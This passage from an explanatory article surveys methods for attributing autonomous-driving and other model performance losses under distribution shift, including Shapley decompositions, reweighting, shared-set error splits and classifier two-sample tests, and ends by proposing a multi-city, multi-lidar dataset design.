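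| | Average loss | Loss with BLIP-2 features |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% | 39.4% |
| Day to night | 31.0% | 7.9% |
| Both | 28.6% | 15.2% |
| Shapley share of urban scene | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| Shapley share of night | 14.2% | −8.2% |

On average, changing both factors reduced accuracy slightly less than changing either one alone. For the BLIP-2 model, night's share of the loss is negative, because the model did much better in the city at night than by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make important edges stand out. VISTA builds its scenes from recorded drives, so another possibility is that the urban night scenes show easier streets than the urban day scenes.

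The shares also depend heavily on the model. After a single change of condition, a small convolutional network completed 41% of its drives on average, while the BLIP-2 model completed 89%. No single figure can therefore describe how much worse driving models perform at night or in an urban scene. Mallak and Maalouf tested only some of the 96 possible conditions defined by their five factors, so their results can't give Shapley values for all five.

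Results from simulation also depend on the simulator. The segmentation network that Sun and colleagues trained on clear daytime scenes lost the most accuracy at night, both in the simulated SHIFT data (a relative loss of 49%) and on real images from BDD100K (57%). In VIPER, another synthetic dataset, the largest loss was only 11%, and it came from rain. A researcher who used only VIPER would have wrongly concluded that rain was the most important factor.

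### Reweighting the source data

Some combinations of factors are too expensive to record. Researchers can estimate a model's score on these combinations by reweighting existing data, which means counting some source examples more heavily than others.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of driving in city A is at night, compared with 35% in city B. A planner trained in city A succeeds there in 60% of daytime scenarios and 40% of night ones, or 56% overall. Weighting each night scenario by 35 / 20 = 1.75 and each daytime one by 65 / 80 = 0.81 lowers the overall rate to 53%. If the planner's measured success rate in city B is 48%, the extra night driving accounts for 3 of the 8 percentage points lost.

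Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, combine reweighting with Shapley values:

1. The researcher draws a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which others. Each variable's dependence on its causes is a mechanism that may differ between source and target.
2. For each mechanism, classifiers learn to tell source examples from target ones. Their outputs give the weights that make the source data behave as if that mechanism had switched.
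3. The researcher multiplies the weights for a chosen set of mechanisms and calculates the model's score on the reweighted source data.
4. After repeating this for every set, the researcher calculates each mechanism's Shapley value.

One test of the method used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. The researchers had removed some older patients from the training data. The method attributed 29.5% of the added error to age. Adding older patients to the training data shrank the drop in performance by 36.6%, so the attribution was a reasonable guide to how much this would help.

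*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) covers a closer parallel to sensor rigs and annotation policy. The study used brain scans of 53 patients from four centres, in which seven annotators had outlined lesions. The table gives the average loss attributed to each cause and its standard deviation, in points of an overlap score similar to IoU.

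| What changed | Attributed to scanning | Attributed to annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 8.9 |
| Centre | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 2.6 ± 5.8 |

The method assigned the larger share to the intended cause both times, but every standard deviation is larger than its average, so the result for any one pair of annotators or centres could be quite different from the average. No comparable study of a driving model seems to have been published.

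The method would be difficult to apply to driving. Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal graph is correct, that the data include every relevant variable and that every target condition also occurs in the source. Boston recordings contain no left-hand traffic, so reweighting them cannot show how a model would perform in it. Two lidars may also produce such different patterns of points that a classifier can tell which one recorded each scan, and then no source scans can stand in for target ones. The method also needs a separate error for each example. Success rates and path errors provide one, but average precision does not, because it is calculated by ranking the detections from the whole test set together.

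### Separating familiar cases from new ones

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem of missing conditions by comparing source and target only on the cases they share. If *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the frequencies of input *x* in the source and target, they give it a weight in the shared set proportional to

*p*(*x*) *q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*))

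This is large for inputs that are common in both places and zero for any input that is missing from one. In practice, a classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the examples that it finds hard to place get the most weight. The researcher then measures the model's error four times. With invented error rates, the result might be:

| Examples | Error | Increase | Meaning of the increase |
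|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | – | – |
| Source, weighted to the shared set | 24% | 4 | Hard but familiar cases are more common |
| Target, weighted to the shared set | 30% | 6 | The same cases now have different correct outputs |
| Target | 42% | 12 | Some cases are new or were rare in training |

Each cause needs a different remedy. Reweighting the training data may be enough for hard but familiar cases, while cases missing from the data require new recordings. If the correct outputs have changed, the developer needs labels from the target city or an extra input that explains the change.

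Cai and colleagues demonstrated this last remedy on a model that predicts whether people have jobs. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the model's inputs, and their method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between inputs and outputs. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. An apparent concept shift can therefore come from a missing input, such as lane direction for a driving planner.

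This split wouldn't settle the dispute over whether car boxes differ between KITTI and Waymo's data because American cars are longer or because the labellers drew looser boxes. Either cause changes the box counted as correct for the same lidar points, so both belong in the same row of the table.

For images, the researcher has to compare features that a network extracts, so the split depends on the network. Cai and colleagues compared two classifiers of satellite images, one of them trained to make its features look alike in source and target. That classifier lost less from changed features but more from a changed relation between features and labels, and did no better overall. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) presents a method that gives a more detailed split with confidence intervals and doesn't require a detailed causal graph, but this method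 also needs further work before it can analyse raw images.

### Detecting a shift and measuring its effect

A classifier that separates source from target also provides a simple test of whether two sets of recordings differ. If it does no better than chance on new examples, the test has found no difference. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to road data from the Chinese company DiDi. The main dataset contains about 177,000 segments of 10 to 15 seconds in which another vehicle cuts in. A network condensed each segment into 64 numbers describing the road and the movements of the vehicles, and a classifier used these numbers to predict where or when the segment was recorded. Every comparison used the same version of the driving software.

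The classifier told apart data from different weeks in one region with 53.4% accuracy, and data from different regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%. Doubling the advantage over guessing gives a lower bound on how much the two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is about 0.07 between weeks and 0.33 between regions, so the geographic difference that the classifier could detect was almost five times as large as the difference between weeks.

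This doesn't mean the car drove five times worse, because a classifier could easily tell two cities apart by something that has no effect on driving. Lu and colleagues warn that a detectable shift need not change every performance measure equally. The share of segments with an uncomfortable event differed only slightly between the weeks, at 6.24% and 6.08%, and they don't report how much this share changed between regions.

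The same shift can also have different causes. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish real changes in a population from faults in the data. For example, if the lidar records fewer points per car in a new city, the traffic may be farther away or the lidar may be dirty, and cleaning the lidar would fix only the second problem.

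Lu and colleagues also used reweighting to predict event rates. In a broader set of traffic scenes, the rate was 1.10% on one day and 1.18% two days later. Reweighting the first day's data gave an estimate of 1.17% for the later day, which reduced the relative error from 6.5% to 1.0%. But their procedure reweights only when the shift is moderate, meaning a classifier accuracy of roughly 51% to 60%. At 66.5%, the regions are too different for reweighting. The method therefore works for day-to-day changes but not for the geographic shift that a developer entering a new city would most want to analyse.

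### A dataset that could settle the question

The most useful new dataset would cover several cities, using several sensor rigs on one vehicle and a single labeling policy. Parts of this design already exist. *3DLabelProp* (2025) shows a scene from the PandaSet dataset scanned simultaneously by a rotating 64-beam lidar and a solid-state lidar. Bosch's car carried paired lidars through 33 cities, so scoring each city separately could show how much the lidar's effect varies from city to city.

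With two rigs and two cities, researchers would train a detector on each of the four combinations and test each detector on all four. The 16 scores would include one from a reference model for every combination, enough to divide both the drop and the transfer gap. Each combination would need the same number of scenes and labelled objects, and no street could appear in both the training and test data.

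Recording with both rigs at once makes the estimate of the interaction more precise. An interaction is calculated from four scores, so if each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the interaction has a standard error of 3 points. The 7-point interaction in the first example would then be barely distinguishable from chance. When both rigs record the same scenes, much of the random variation affects both scores and cancels out. The rigs can't occupy exactly the same place on the roof, however, so they should swap positions during the recording.

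A second team could measure the effect of labelling by relabelling part of the data under different rules. Both sets of boxes would surround the same cars, so differences in box size would come from how people draw the boxes, not from the size of the cars.

Two cities would still differ in many ways. A larger study could include cities with left-hand and right-hand traffic and, within each group, cities with small cars and cities with large cars. Each of the four combinations would need at least two cities, because otherwise researchers could mistake the peculiarities of one city for an effect of its traffic side or car sizes. Local driving habits would remain the hardest factor to isolate, since researchers can mount a second lidar on a car but would need a simulator to combine Boston's driving habits with Singapore's streets.
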